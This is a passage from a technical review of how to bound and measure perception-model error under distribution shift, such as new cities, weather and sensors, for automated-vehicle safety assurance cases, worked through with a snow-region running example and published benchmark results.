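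With logits and ordinary training, the mean gap fell from 15.3 to 11.9 points in their experiments, but coverage also fell, from 98.9% to 93.4%. That is a failure rate of 6.6%, more than six times the 1% permitted at δ = 0.01. Mishra and Liu report that their method exceeds the permitted rate over a small range of δ, and suspect that the domain classifier sometimes overestimates the overlap.

The method also assumes that the classifier's errors inside the overlap make up no larger share of target images than of source images. This is false in the running example if the cities differ only in the frequency of snow, because every kind of scene then lies in the overlap, and errors make up 0.93% of northern scenes but 0.50% of temperate ones. A violation of 0.43 points would be hard to notice in a benchmark with gaps of 12 points, but it is most of the margin between the source error and the limit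 the developers want to claim.

### The running example

With 10,000 labelled source scenes, 100,000 target scenes and δ = 0.05, the sampling term is

√[(10,000 + 400,000) · ln(20) / (2 · 10,000 · 100,000)] ≈ 2.5 percentage points

Adding the source error of 0.5% gives a bound of 3.0% even if the critic finds no discrepancy. At the δ of 0.01 used in the experiments, the bound would be 3.6%. To cut the sampling term to 0.5 points at δ = 0.05, the developers would need about 240,000 labelled source scenes if they had unlimited target scenes, or about 600,000 with the 100,000 target scenes they have.

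Most of this cost comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the largest possible variation even when errors and disagreements are rare. The developers could use exact binomial limits instead. Suppose they train the critic on half of their unlabelled scenes, and it disagrees with the classifier on 500 of the remaining 50,000 in each city. They calculate three limits and allow each a 1.67% chance of being wrong:

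| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Source error | at most 0.67% |
| Disagreement in the northern city | at most 1.10% |
| Disagreement in the temperate city | at least 0.91% |
| Bound on target error | 0.67% + 1.10% − 0.91% ≈ 0.86% |

With the data the developers already have, the bound now supports the 1% claim only if the critic's discrepancy is no more than about 0.14 points. If the true target error were 0.93%, the assumption would require that discrepancy to be at least 0.43 points, and the bound would be about 1.3%. The claim would then be true, but a valid bound could not confirm it without more data.

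The size of the discrepancy depends on the choice of critic. With a flexible critic, it could reach 90 points, like the disparity discrepancy. At the other extreme, if the deployed classifier outputs a single score for "pedestrian in the path" and the critic is linear in that score, the critic can only move the decision threshold or reverse the answers. Moving the threshold makes it disagree with the classifier on scenes whose scores lie between the old and new thresholds. If 3% of northern scenes and 1% of temperate scenes had scores in that range, the discrepancy would be 2 points, and the bound would be 2.5% before any allowance for sampling.

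If the scores were distributed alike in both cities, this simple critic would find no discrepancy and the claim would pass. The developers would then be assuming that confident mistakes are no more common in the north. They have no evidence for that, since both the critic and the classifier depend only on the score. Of the 11 collections in the 2023 tests, only the tissue samples have two classes, so there is also little test evidence for classifiers like theirs.

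### What the record says about one new region

Rosenfeld and Garg write that their condition "holds in practice effectively 100% of the time". The 98.9% coverage is 89 valid bounds out of 90. If these were 90 independent draws from the shifts a manufacturer will meet, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be about 5%, compared with the promised 1%.

The draws are not independent, because the same shifts recur with different training methods and several shifts come from the same collection. If each collection is counted once, one of the 11 has a failure, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 36%. The shift to the northern city is also unlikely to be typical of a set that includes clip art, sketches and pixelated photographs.

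The sampling term may have hidden some failures of the assumption. Without it, coverage with ordinary training fell from 98.9% to 75.6%, and the failed predictions overestimated accuracy by 7.2 points on average. Some of these failures are due to chance, since a few test sets contained only 68 images, and the standard error of a rate measured on so few can be 6 points. But if others occurred because the true discrepancy exceeded the critic's, larger samples would make coverage worse, because the sampling term that covered those cases would shrink.

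If target labels later show that the true error is far enough below the bound, the assumption must have held, unless the samples were unrepresentative, which is very unlikely. Rosenfeld and Garg could prove that it held for 25.7% of the larger test sets with logits and 55.7% with features. The test was inconclusive for the others.

The experiments also concern much higher error rates. The lowest true target error among the 17 pairs compared by Marchant and colleagues was 8.8%. A bound that holds with a margin of 15 points is little evidence of whether a critic would detect a rise from 0.5% to 1.1%. More unlabelled scenes would not help, because they cannot reveal the true labelling, as *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) also finds.

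Critics can also be used more modestly, as alarms for harmful shifts. Marchant and colleagues trained them to detect such shifts in medical records with five grades of heart disease. With 20 target records, the area under the ROC curve was 0.98 with the new loss and 0.91 with an older one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. A manufacturer could use a similar alarm, instead of a distance between domains, to decide where to label scenes first.

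Those labelled tests would also provide a more relevant record than the benchmarks do. After twenty earlier cities without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate would still be the 14% calculated before, and lowering it to 5% would take 59 such cities. Each city would need enough labelled scenes to show that its true error was below the bound. For a bound of 1%, that means at least 299 scenes, the same number that would establish the claim directly in the new city.

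## Measured perception error across regions, seasons and sensors

Unlike the developers in the running example, researchers using public driving datasets have labels from many places and conditions. They can train a model in one setting, test it in another and look for the cause of any drop in accuracy. Their results indicate which assumptions fail on real roads, and whether a distance between two domains helps predict the drop.

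Most of these results are benchmark scores, not error probabilities, so they cannot be put into the bounds. A 3D detector draws a box around each object, and *intersection over union* (IoU) is the volume that box shares with the annotated one, divided by the total volume the two cover. *Average precision* (AP) combines missed objects and false detections into one score, and counts a detection as correct only if its IoU exceeds a threshold. In segmentation, a network labels every pixel, and *mean IoU* (mIoU) is the average of the IoUs for each class, calculated from pixels instead of volumes. An mIoU of 60% therefore does not mean that 40% of pixels are wrong.

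### German and American cars

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, trained lidar-based car detectors on five datasets and tested each detector on all five. KITTI covers the area around Karlsruhe in clear daytime weather, and Waymo covers Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. On Waymo data, for unobstructed cars within 30 metres, a detector trained on Waymo scored 85.3%, while the same type of detector trained on KITTI scored 11.9%.

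To find the cause, the researchers lowered the IoU threshold from its usual 0.7, with KITTI as the target. Below 0.4, detectors trained on the other datasets did about as well as KITTI's own. They had found the cars but drawn boxes of the wrong size. At a threshold of 0.7, the car counts as missed even if its box is perfectly placed and only 12% too small in each dimension, because the IoU is then 0.88³, or 0.68.

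Wang and colleagues then tried several corrections. The table gives the 3D AP of the KITTI detector for the same group of nearby cars:

| Version of the detector | On Waymo | On nuScenes | On Argoverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 11.9% | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuned on KITTI scenes with cars resized to the target's average | 53.3% | 23.9% | 48.2% |
| Fine-tuned on ten labelled target scenes | 70.9% | 21.7% | 49.2% |
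| Unchanged, but with the true size given to each detected car | 77.1% | 33.5% | 65.7% |
| Trained on the target dataset instead | 85.3% | 38.1% | 57.8% |

They conclude that the difference in car sizes between regions explains most of the gap, and the figures support this. Using the true car sizes closes 89% of the gap on Waymo and 81% on nuScenes, while correcting only the average size closes 56% and 43%.

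Much of this loss is concept shift. A lidar scans only the near side of a car, so a short car and a long one can produce almost the same points when scanned from behind. Around Karlsruhe those points usually belong to a compact car about 4 metres long, while in Phoenix they may well belong to a 5-metre pickup. Weighting the German scans to match the American ones would not help, because the detector would still learn German lengths from them.

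This kind of concept shift is easier to correct than most because the size of a car is part of its label. If cars of a given size produce the same scans in both countries and only the frequency of each size differs, the change is called *label shift*. Developers could then weight each labelled car by how common its size is in the target country. Wang and colleagues suggest vehicle offices and car-sales websites as sources for average sizes. In their data, the label-shift condition held only roughly because the lidars also differed.

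Annotation rules may also have contributed. The Waymo dataset has four object types and KITTI has eight, so some vehicles that count as cars in Waymo might be vans or trucks in KITTI. The researchers checked that most boxes fit tightly around the lidar points, so it is unlikely that American annotators drew looser boxes. But counting pickups as cars could make even tight boxes larger on average, and the scores do not show how much of the size difference comes from category definitions.

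Whether the loss matters depends on how the assurance case defines error. An emergency-braking system approaching a car from behind needs to know the position of the car's rear bumper much more than the car's length. At a threshold of 0.4, the detectors moved to KITTI would show almost no loss.

### Weather and darkness

The main benchmark for bad weather is the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences (ACDC). According to the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), it contains 1,000 images each of fog, rain and snow and 1,006 of night, all from Switzerland. Its annotators used the same 19 classes as Cityscapes, an older clear-weather dataset, and this removes one source of concept shift. According to *ICM* (2026), researchers usually train a network on 2,975 labelled Cityscapes images and then adapt it with 1,600 unlabelled ACDC images.

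Networks built on large pretrained backbones, often called foundation models, do much better on ACDC than earlier networks. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick, 2025) lists mIoU scores of 56–65% for two older adaptation methods and 72.6% for a later one. Two methods with large backbones reach about 78% without using images from the target domain.

The paper also separates the conditions. The researchers used REIN, which adds small trainable adapters to a frozen backbone, and trained it first on Cityscapes. They then fine-tuned one version on ACDC's clear-weather images and another on images from all conditions:

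| Fine-tuning images | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather only | 78.6% | 83.5% | 78.7% | 77.0% | 57.8% |
| All conditions | 78.8% | 85.5% | 82.4% | 82.5% | 62.1% |

These scores come from a validation set with only about 100 images per adverse condition, so small differences may be due to chance.

With the large backbone, a network fine-tuned only in clear weather scored less than 2 points lower in snow than in clear conditions. Overlap failed for its ACDC training images because none of them showed snow. A failure of overlap removes the theoretical guarantee but does not necessarily reduce accuracy. The backbone's pretraining images probably included snow, and it is unclear whether an assessor should count them when checking for overlap.

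The clear-weather version scored 21 points lower at night than in clear conditions, and the version trained on night images still scored 17 points lower. Unfamiliar inputs therefore don't explain most of the gap. Night images contain less information, and even a network trained on both clear and night images does badly at night. This weakens the common assumption that the joint error λ is negligible, although a network that does well in both conditions might still exist.

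Results for a smaller network follow the same pattern. *LiDSeg* (2026) reports 54.9–56.0% at night, its weakest condition, after joint training on adverse conditions. Models trained on just one of fog, rain or snow transferred well to the other two. The paper attributes this to all three mainly scattering and weakening light, in much the same way for each colour channel. Developers with few snowy images might therefore benefit from training on rain and fog.

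The small loss in snow is encouraging for the running example, but an average over 19 classes can hide a large change in one of them. If the score for pedestrians alone fell by 19 points, the mIoU would fall by only one.

### New cities and new sensors

The effect of a new city is difficult to measure separately because datasets from different cities usually come from different vehicles. In the 2020 study, the Lyft data come from Palo Alto and part of the Waymo data from neighbouring Mountain View. The detector trained on Lyft data scored 64.7% in 3D on Waymo data, compared with 85.3% for the detector trained on Waymo data. The two datasets used different lidars, and only Waymo's included rain and night. A 21-point loss between datasets from partly the same region is a reason not to attribute such losses to geography alone.

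Some of the difference between datasets comes only from a different mix of familiar cases. *MAGneT-3D* (2026), which compares four driving datasets for camera-based detection, finds that objects appear at very different positions relative to the vehicle. This can change a detector's score even if it handles every position as well as before. For example, a detector trained and tested on KITTI had a bird's-eye-view AP of 88.8% for cars within 30 metres and 28.8% for cars at 50–70 metres. Developers could correct for a change in distances with importance weights, as they did for snow, if their source data contain enough distant cars. But the four datasets also use different object categories, which input weights can't correct for, so someone has to map the categories onto each other or relabel the objects.

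A new sensor can produce inputs that the source domain does not contain. Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* by simulating the cameras of an SUV and a subcompact car. The subcompact's cameras were closer together and 50 cm lower. Both sets of six cameras recorded the same 700 training and 150 validation scenes at the same moments, so the weather, streets and objects were identical. Even so, detectors trained on one set were significantly less accurate on the other. The most robust detectors were those that build an overhead map of the surroundings and use the known camera positions to find the matching part of each image.

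Overlap fails here because a camera on an SUV never takes a picture from the height of a subcompact. The covariate shift assumption can also fail if the detector doesn't receive the camera's position as an input, because identical images would then need different distance labels. On a flat road, a point 34 metres ahead of a level camera mounted 1.7 metres above the ground appears at the same height in the image as a point 24 metres ahead of one mounted at 1.2 metres.

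Lidar detectors also transfer poorly between datasets. *GBlobs* (2025) attributes this to the number of beams and the vertical field of view, which determine the pattern of points that a detector learns. Sensor layouts can differ even between vehicles from one manufacturer. Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita (2025), in *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection*, address the loss of accuracy between vehicle platforms with different layouts by training on several datasets together and then fine-tuning on data from each layout.

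Embacher and colleagues instead convert whole datasets by reconstructing each scene in 3D and rendering it from the new camera positions. This reduced the loss for every detector they examined. A manufacturer could use this method to adapt an existing labelled test to a new vehicle, because the objects and their labels stay the same. An assessor would need evidence that detectors make the same mistakes on rendered images as on real ones.

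### Dividing a loss between inputs and labels

When target labels are available, developers can estimate how much of a loss comes from different inputs and how much from different labels for the same inputs. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, do this with a distribution C of inputs that are common in both domains. Its density is proportional to

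P_S(*x*) · P_T(*x*) / [P_S(*x*) + P_T(*x*)]

Let R_S(*x*) and R_T(*x*) be the probabilities that the model is wrong about input *x* in the source and target domains. Then:

ε_T − ε_S = (E_C[R_S] − E_S[R_S]) + E_C[R_T − R_S] + (E_T[R_T] − E_C[R_T])

The first term is large if hard but familiar inputs have become more frequent. The middle term compares the two domains on the same inputs, so it measures the effect of changed labels. The last term is large if the model does badly on inputs that are rare or missing in the source. A domain classifier supplies the weights that make the source and target samples representative of C.

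The method has limits as a check on importance weighting. Suppose the developers later label northern scenes and find an error in snow of 4%, twice the source value, with no change in other scenes. The target error is then 1.53%, an increase of 1.03 points. If *x* records only whether there is snow, the increase divides as follows:

| Part of the loss | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Hard but familiar conditions are more frequent | 0.04 |
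| Errors differ under the same condition | 0.09 |
| Conditions that are rare in the source | 0.90 |

The weighted estimate of 0.93% was 0.60 points too low because the errors changed, even though the middle term, which covers changed errors, looks negligible. C contains only 4.4% snow, so most of the additional snow errors count towards the last term instead. A small middle term is therefore not evidence that weighting would have given the right figure.

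The division also needs many labels when applied to whole images. If a domain classifier classifies 95% of scenes correctly, about half the weight of C falls on the 5% of northern scenes that look temperate. A test of 1,000 labelled northern scenes would contain about 50 of these, which is too few to measure a change of one percentage point.

Cai and colleagues applied the method mainly to US census data, where the task was to predict whether a person had a job. In three cases the analysis suggested three different remedies:

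- A model trained in West Virginia had an accuracy of 70% there and 61% in Maryland, mostly because of changed labels. The researchers had left out education, which differs between the states. When they included it, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.
- Another training set contained too many people aged 25 or under. Reweighting it raised accuracy in the general population from 69% to 80%.
- A third training set contained nobody over 25. The researchers needed data from older people, which raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

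They also examined satellite images, with training images from before 2013 and target images from 2016 or later. For an ordinarily trained network, most of the loss came from a change in the distribution of its features. Domain-adversarial training reduced this part, but the loss from the same features having different labels grew, and the network was no more accurate on the target. Johansson and colleagues had already described in theory how this could happen.

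A larger survey, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), examined 172 pairs of domains from eight tabular datasets. The most common shift was in the distribution of labels given the input, and training methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) also applies the decomposition by Cai and colleagues to tabular data.

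Most of this evidence therefore comes from tabular data, and it may overstate the problem for images. Concept shift is probably rarer in pedestrian detection, because a photograph usually shows whether a person is in the road, whereas a row of census data omits much of what determines whether somebody has a job. But a scan or an image can also omit facts such as car length or camera height, and such gaps are likely to be more common at night or at long range.

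### Whether the visible shift predicts the hidden one

Developers without target labels could account for concept shift if its size were related to something they can measure. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) looked for such a relationship in two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social-science experiments. The data cover 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites.

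Adjusting for participants' age, gender, education and similar characteristics was not enough to predict the result at another site. The adjusted 95% prediction intervals contained the actual result less than 95% of the time, and in some cases less often than unadjusted intervals.

The researchers then measured both shifts in standard deviations. For the visible shift, they divided the difference in each characteristic's average by that characteristic's standard deviation, then took the root mean square over all characteristics. For the hidden shift, they divided the remaining difference in the result by the standard deviation of the part of the result that the characteristics did not explain. The hidden shift was usually smaller than the visible one. Prediction intervals that assumed it was no larger had valid coverage and were much shorter than worst-case intervals.

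Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which many small random influences change the population. These affect recorded and unrecorded characteristics alike, so the size of the change in the recorded ones indicates the size of the change in the others. The researchers don't expect the model to hold everywhere, for example when one study recruits university students and another recruits only middle-aged people.

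A northern winter is closer to this counterexample than to a random disturbance, because snow changes conditions strongly in one direction. Even if the pattern applied to road scenes, it would give too loose a limit. The share of snow differs by 0.28 between the cities and has a standard deviation of 0.14 in the source, so the visible shift is 2 standard deviations. The classifier's errors have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so the hidden shift could add as much as 14 points to the weighted estimate of 0.93%. To keep the total below 1%, the visible shift would have to be about 0.01 standard deviations.

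### Whether distances rank domains by loss

Distances between domains cannot give a usable figure in the running example, but they might still show which cities will reduce a classifier's accuracy the most. Sicilia and colleagues found at best a moderate relationship between distance and loss of accuracy for image and text classifiers.

The detection scores from the 2020 study allow a further test that doesn't require calculating any distance. The HΔH-divergence, the maximum mean discrepancy and the Wasserstein distance all have the same value in both directions. If they determined the loss, a detector moved from Lyft to nuScenes would lose as much as one moved from nuScenes to Lyft. The bird's-eye-view scores for nearby cars show large differences:

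| Pair of datasets | Change in score, first to second | Change in score, second to first |
|---|---|---|
| Lyft and nuScenes | −26.7 points | +15.6 points |
| Waymo and nuScenes | −34.6 points | +5.4 points |
| KITTI and Argoverse | −32.2 points | −9.7 points |
| KITTI and Waymo | −42.8 points | −38.2 points |
| Lyft and Waymo | −3.2 points | −2.2 points |

The five datasets allow 20 such moves, and in four of them the score rose. Even the symmetric distance that best fits all 20 changes in hindsight would have a linear correlation of only 0.71 with the loss. Sensor quality is one reason. Waymo scans contain about ten times as many points per car as nuScenes scans, so a domain classifier could easily separate them, but the extra points help a detector trained on nuScenes. Wang, Chen and colleagues infer that good sensors matter more in testing than in training.

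Symmetry is less of a problem for developers who have one classifier and want to rank several target cities, but a distance calculated from the inputs alone has other weaknesses. It would be the same for every detector in the SUV experiment, although some were much more robust than others. It also doesn't depend on how error is defined, whereas the drop in performance on KITTI almost disappeared at a lower IoU threshold. In ACDC, foggy images look very different from clear ones, yet the clear-weather network scored 5 points higher in fog, perhaps because the foggy scenes were simpler. Ferreira and colleagues similarly propose judging runtime monitors by how well they detect wrong predictions rather than unfamiliar inputs.

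Measures that use the model's own behaviour may predict error better. In *Defensive Perception*, Vogt, Buehler and Schutera (2023) randomly switched off parts of a network several times and measured how much its answers varied. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the error on handwritten digits rotated in steps of 5 degrees, up to 90 degrees.

This is an easy test because the error rises with the angle, so any measure that also rises with the angle will rank the rotations well. The network's ordinary confidence had a rank correlation about nine percentage points lower, which is still high. But confidence fell by only 14% while performance dropped by over 90%, so a measure can rank domains almost correctly without indicating how large the loss is.

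Cities differ in many ways at once, so ranking them is harder than ranking rotations. If the developers in the running example use a distance to decide which cities to label first, they should also label some scenes from cities that appear similar to the source. Otherwise they would miss cities where the distance is small but the loss is large.

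## Engineering studies that carry test results into a safety argument

Bounds and field measurements describe how often a model is wrong, but an assurance case must also show how often its errors lead to danger. In *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, Kaindl and Kramer (2020) propose using generalization bounds to show this. Safety engineers set a tolerable hazard rate, the highest rate at which a dangerous situation may arise, and work out how each component contributes to it. Under the proposal, they would use an upper bound on the model's error probability in this calculation instead of the measured error. If the bound were too high, the developers would add training data and try again.

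Kaindl and Kramer concede that bounds for deep networks were still too high by orders of magnitude. This matters less for a frozen classifier, because a binomial limit is enough to bound its source error. They also warn that adding hard cases after each round can make the data unrepresentative of the intended domain. Repeating the test also makes a false success more likely. If the developers calculate a 95% bound in each of five rounds and stop at the first success, their chance of accepting a bound that is too low can be as high as 25%.

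### From a hazard to a single image

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) works through each step between system safety and model performance for an aircraft system that warns taxiing pilots about No Entry signs. The safety assessment allows one failure of the alert per 1,000 flight hours because the pilots are also watching for the signs. Pai then uses a fault tree, which traces a hazard back to combinations of component failures, to allocate the sign detector a failure probability of 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.

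The detector examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least 6 of them. The alert therefore fails if the detector misses the sign in 7 or more. If it misses each image independently with probability *p*:

Pr[alert fails] = Σ C(12, *i*) · *p*^*i* · (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*), summed over *i* = 7, …, 12

If the detector misses one image in ten (*p* = 0.1), the system's failure probability is about 0.00005 per operation. The detector therefore appears good enough, since the target allows two failures in 10,000 operations. The failure probability rises to that limit at *p* = 0.124. Pai calculates that developers need 26,393 independent samples to measure *p* to within 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124.

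Pai's *p* covers only images that contain a sign. The source limit of 0.63% in the running example covers all scenes, so the developers would need a separate limit for misses. If a pedestrian is in the path in 1% of scenes, the 10,000 labelled scenes include only about 100 such cases, and even a test with no misses would give an upper limit of 3% on the miss rate.

### Errors in boxes and pixels

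A decision about whether a sign is present is either right or wrong, but other perception outputs can be partly correct, as when a detector draws a box slightly too small or a segmentation network labels most of a pedestrian correctly. The weighting identity also holds for losses that measure partial errors, and Hoeffding's inequality applies if the loss has a known range. Exact binomial limits need a yes-or-no event, which developers can define, for instance as some part of a pedestrian lying outside all the predicted boxes.

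Average pixel accuracy is a poor measure of whether a network detects pedestrians. In a 1,920 × 1,080 image from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, an adult 50 metres away is roughly 60 pixels tall and 17 wide, and covers about 0.05% of the image. A network could miss that person in every image and still classify 99.95% of pixels correctly.

### Correlated frames

Pai's formula also treats the 12 images as independent trials, although they show the same sign in the same light within a few seconds. Vogt and colleagues use such similarity to save computing time, spreading the repeated runs of their uncertainty estimate over consecutive frames instead of doing them all on each frame.

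Suppose low sun blinds the camera in 2% of taxi operations, and the detector then misses 90% of images. In all other operations it misses 8.4%. The average is still 10%, so the detector meets its requirement. But when the sun is low, it almost always misses at least 7 of the 12 images, so the alert fails in about 2% of all operations. That is 100 times the target and 400 times the figure from the formula. Measuring only the average miss rate cannot reveal this difference, because the average is the same in both calculations.

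Developers could avoid the independence assumption by counting whole encounters instead of images. They would then need about 15,000 independent taxi operations without a missed alert to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 2 in 10,000.

Correlation also reduces the value of a test set. If *n* scenes come from clips of *m* frames each, and the errors within a clip have a correlation of *r*, the scenes are worth about

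*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1) · *r*]

independent ones. Suppose the 10,000 scenes in the running example were really 1,000 clips of ten frames, with *r* = 0.5. They would be worth about 1,800 independent scenes with 9 errors, and the upper limit on the source error would rise from 0.63% to about 0.86%. If all ten frames in each clip were practically identical, it would be about 1.05%. The developers could then no longer show an error below 1% even in the temperate city.

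### Test results under a new operating profile

Reliability engineers dealt with changes in operating profile long before perception networks existed. For example, a nuclear protection system must shut down the reactor after different kinds of incident. Engineers test it on simulated incidents in the proportions they expect, but the actual proportions may differ. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculate an upper limit on the probability of failure that allows for this difference.

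Let *n*_i be the number of tests in class *i*, and *p*_i the share of that class in actual use. If no test failed, the failure probability per demand is, with confidence 1 − α, at most

ln(1/α) · max(*p*_i / *n*_i), over all classes *i*

The proof covers every combination of failure probabilities *q*_i that gives an error-free test with probability at least α. Since (1 − *q*)^*n* ≤ e^(−*qn*), they all satisfy Σ *n*_i · *q*_i ≤ ln(1/α). The combination with the highest failure probability in use puts all the failures into the class with the fewest tests relative to its share in use. With only one class, the formula is the rule of three.

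The engineers must know the new profile, and the classes must not overlap. The tests must be independent, and somebody must be able to recognize every failure. The failure probability within each class must also be the same in testing and in use, which is the assumption the developers in the running example make about snow.

When the proportions of classes in the test differ from those in use, the limit is multiplied by the largest ratio of a class's share in use to its share in the test. This ratio is the largest importance weight. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 error-free tests in five classes, one of which has only 6 tests. The limit is 0.1% if the test profile is correct, but 5.1% if that class makes up 10.2% of use instead of 0.2%. Adding 300 tests to this class keeps the limit below 0.23% when any one class may be 10 percentage points more common than expected. Adding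 300 to every class keeps it at 0.1%.

If the classifier in the running example had made no errors, its limit for the northern city would be 3.0 × 0.30 / 200, or 0.45%. With 50 errors the formula does not apply, because it was designed for software that engineers correct and retest from scratch after every failure. The two binomial limits calculated earlier can be used instead, and they give 2.0%. The formula is still useful for planning a test. If snow might make up as much as half of northern scenes, a 1% limit requires at least 150 error-free tests in snow.

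Input profiles are also harder to define for roads than for reactors. In *A Critical-System Assurance Manifesto*, a mailing-list exchange, Bishop (2017) writes that engineers can define an input profile in certain highly constrained situations. His example is again nuclear protection, where a safety analysis of the plant quantifies how often each kind of demand occurs. For roads, a weather service can supply the frequency of snow in a city, but not how often a dirty lens coincides with a low sun.

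### Reshaping a test set to match operation

When nobody has recorded the relevant conditions, the network's own activations might serve as the classes. Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou (2023), in *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift*, propose removing scenes from the test set until the network's activations on the remaining scenes match those seen in operation.

1. The developers choose some neurons near the network's output and divide the range of each neuron's values into bins. They calculate the range from the limits on pixel values, so that no value in operation can fall outside it.
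2. The vehicle counts how often each neuron's value falls into each bin. It doesn't need to store or transmit images, which helps with privacy.
3. A solver removes the fewest test scenes such that, for every neuron and bin, the remaining test set and the operational data differ by at most a tolerance ε in the share of values in that bin.
4. The developers recalculate the error on the remaining scenes.

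The third step is difficult because removing a scene changes the counts for all the neurons at once. Cheng and colleagues give each removable scene a variable that is 1 if the solver removes it and 0 if not. Multiplying each condition by the number of remaining scenes makes the condition linear, so the problem becomes a mixed integer linear programme, for which standard solvers exist.

Cheng and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits. Sevens, eights and nines each made up around 20% of the test set but were much rarer in the 5,300 images that stood in for operational data. With 20 neurons, a tolerance of 0.01 and up to 20,000 removable images, a laptop usually found the smallest set to remove in under 15 minutes. In most experiments, removing that set brought the digit frequencies closer to those in the operational data. This is encouraging, but they did not report whether the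 recalculated error was close to the true operational error, which is the figure an assurance case needs.

Matching activations does not guarantee a correct error rate, even without concept shift. The conditions apply to each neuron separately, so two neurons that are each active half the time have the same counts whether they are always active together or never. Even if all combinations matched, images with the same activations could have different error rates in the two cities, because features discard information. The tolerance also means that rare scenes can be missing from the reshaped set, such as a kind that makes up 1% of operation when ε = 0.01. If the network were always wrong about such scenes, its error would be about one percentage point higher than calculated.

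The solution may also not be unique. Suppose the developers monitor a single neuron that responds only to snow. To raise the share of snow to at least 29%, the solver keeps all 200 snowy scenes and any 489 of the 9,800 others. The recalculated error could be anywhere from 0.6% to 7.3%, depending on which 489 it keeps. Monitoring more neurons would narrow this range. The developers could also have the solver search for the matching subset with the highest error and report that figure. Alternatively, they could draw a random subset, as in rejection sampling, and apply ordinary confidence limits to it.

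### Shift caused by the system's own behaviour

All these methods treat the operational data as fixed, but a vehicle's decisions influence what its cameras see next. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in *Perceive With Confidence* for a walking robot that has to avoid chairs. Suppose engineers calibrate the robot's obstacle detector using images recorded along its usual paths. With the corrected detector, the robot chooses different paths and sees the chairs from new angles, so it no longer operates under the conditions used for calibration.

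They solve this by calibrating for the worst position in each room. For every calibration room, they find the smallest enlargement of the predicted boxes that would enclose all the chairs from every position in a fixed set available to the robot's planner. They then apply conformal prediction to the enlargements from 400 rooms to get a single enlargement that will be sufficient in a new room with a chosen probability. The guarantee holds with 99% confidence over the choice of calibration rooms, and it doesn't depend on the robot's path.

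The method also avoids the problem of correlated frames because its independent unit is a room, not an image. The boxes are correct from all positions at once, so the robot can treat a spot as occupied only if every view so far has marked it occupied, which quickly shrinks the enlarged obstacles.

For a safety rate of 85%, the boxes had to grow by 0.73 metres on each side. A calibration that averaged over positions instead of using the worst position enlarged them by only 0.02 metres. The researchers compared the two calibrations on a real robot in 30 arrangements of chairs. The robot was safe in 90% of trials with the worst-case calibration. With the averaged calibration, it misclassified occupied space as free in every trial and hit a chair in half of them.

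These trials are strong evidence that the shift matters, but weaker evidence for the 85% figure, because three unsafe trials in 30 are compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to 24%. The calibration also used simulated rooms, so its guarantee does not strictly cover real ones. In principle, 400 rooms could support a failure rate of about 1.1% at the same confidence if the engineers enlarged the boxes enough for the worst room, but a robot might then find no free path. The method also assumes that obstacles don't move, so it can't yet be used around pedestrians.

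The developers in the running example have a similar problem if a human driver recorded their scenes. An automated vehicle may keep a different distance from the kerb or brake earlier, and its cameras would then film pedestrians from other positions.

### Combining the evidence

A safety argument has to add up several such uncertainties. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, show how to do this for a detector of German stop signs. A dangerous failure occurs when the detector overlooks a sign and gives no warning that it might be wrong. The target is a probability of at most 0.2%, with 99.99% confidence. The table shows how high the upper limit from the test may be as the argument takes in more facts:

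| Added to the argument | Highest permitted limit from the test |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the test | 0.20% |
| The detector is used outside its intended scope 0.05% of the time | 0.15% |
| At least 30% of dangerous failures trigger a warning | 0.21% |
| GPS detects about half of the uses outside the scope | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of the test labels are wrong | 0.15% |

Wrong labels are expensive. With 100,000 test images and no other additions, they reduce the permitted number of missed signs from 148 to 63.

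Kläs and colleagues assume that the detector always fails outside the intended scope. The developers in the running example could treat missing overlap the same way. If people who know the city can show that pedestrians on kicksleds appear in at most 0.04% of scenes, counting every such scene as an error adds only 0.04 percentage points to the bound.

The argument also requires that test inputs represent the intended scope, which excludes a change of inputs, and that labels relate to inputs as they do in operation, which excludes concept shift. Kläs and colleagues calculate an allowance only for wrong labels, but an allowance for shift could be added in the same way. It would have to be very small because the entire target is 0.2%. The sampling term of the critic method is 2.5 percentage points in the running example, more than ten times that target.

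The warnings in the table can come from an *uncertainty wrapper*, a method from Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute. Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, distinguishes between uncertainty caused by the model's own limits, by poor input quality and by use outside the intended scope. The wrapper estimates these separately, outside the model. According to *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022), one part of the wrapper checks the scope, for instance by GPS position, and another estimates the effect of input quality. The wrapper combines the results into an uncertainty estimate for the current input at a requested confidence level.

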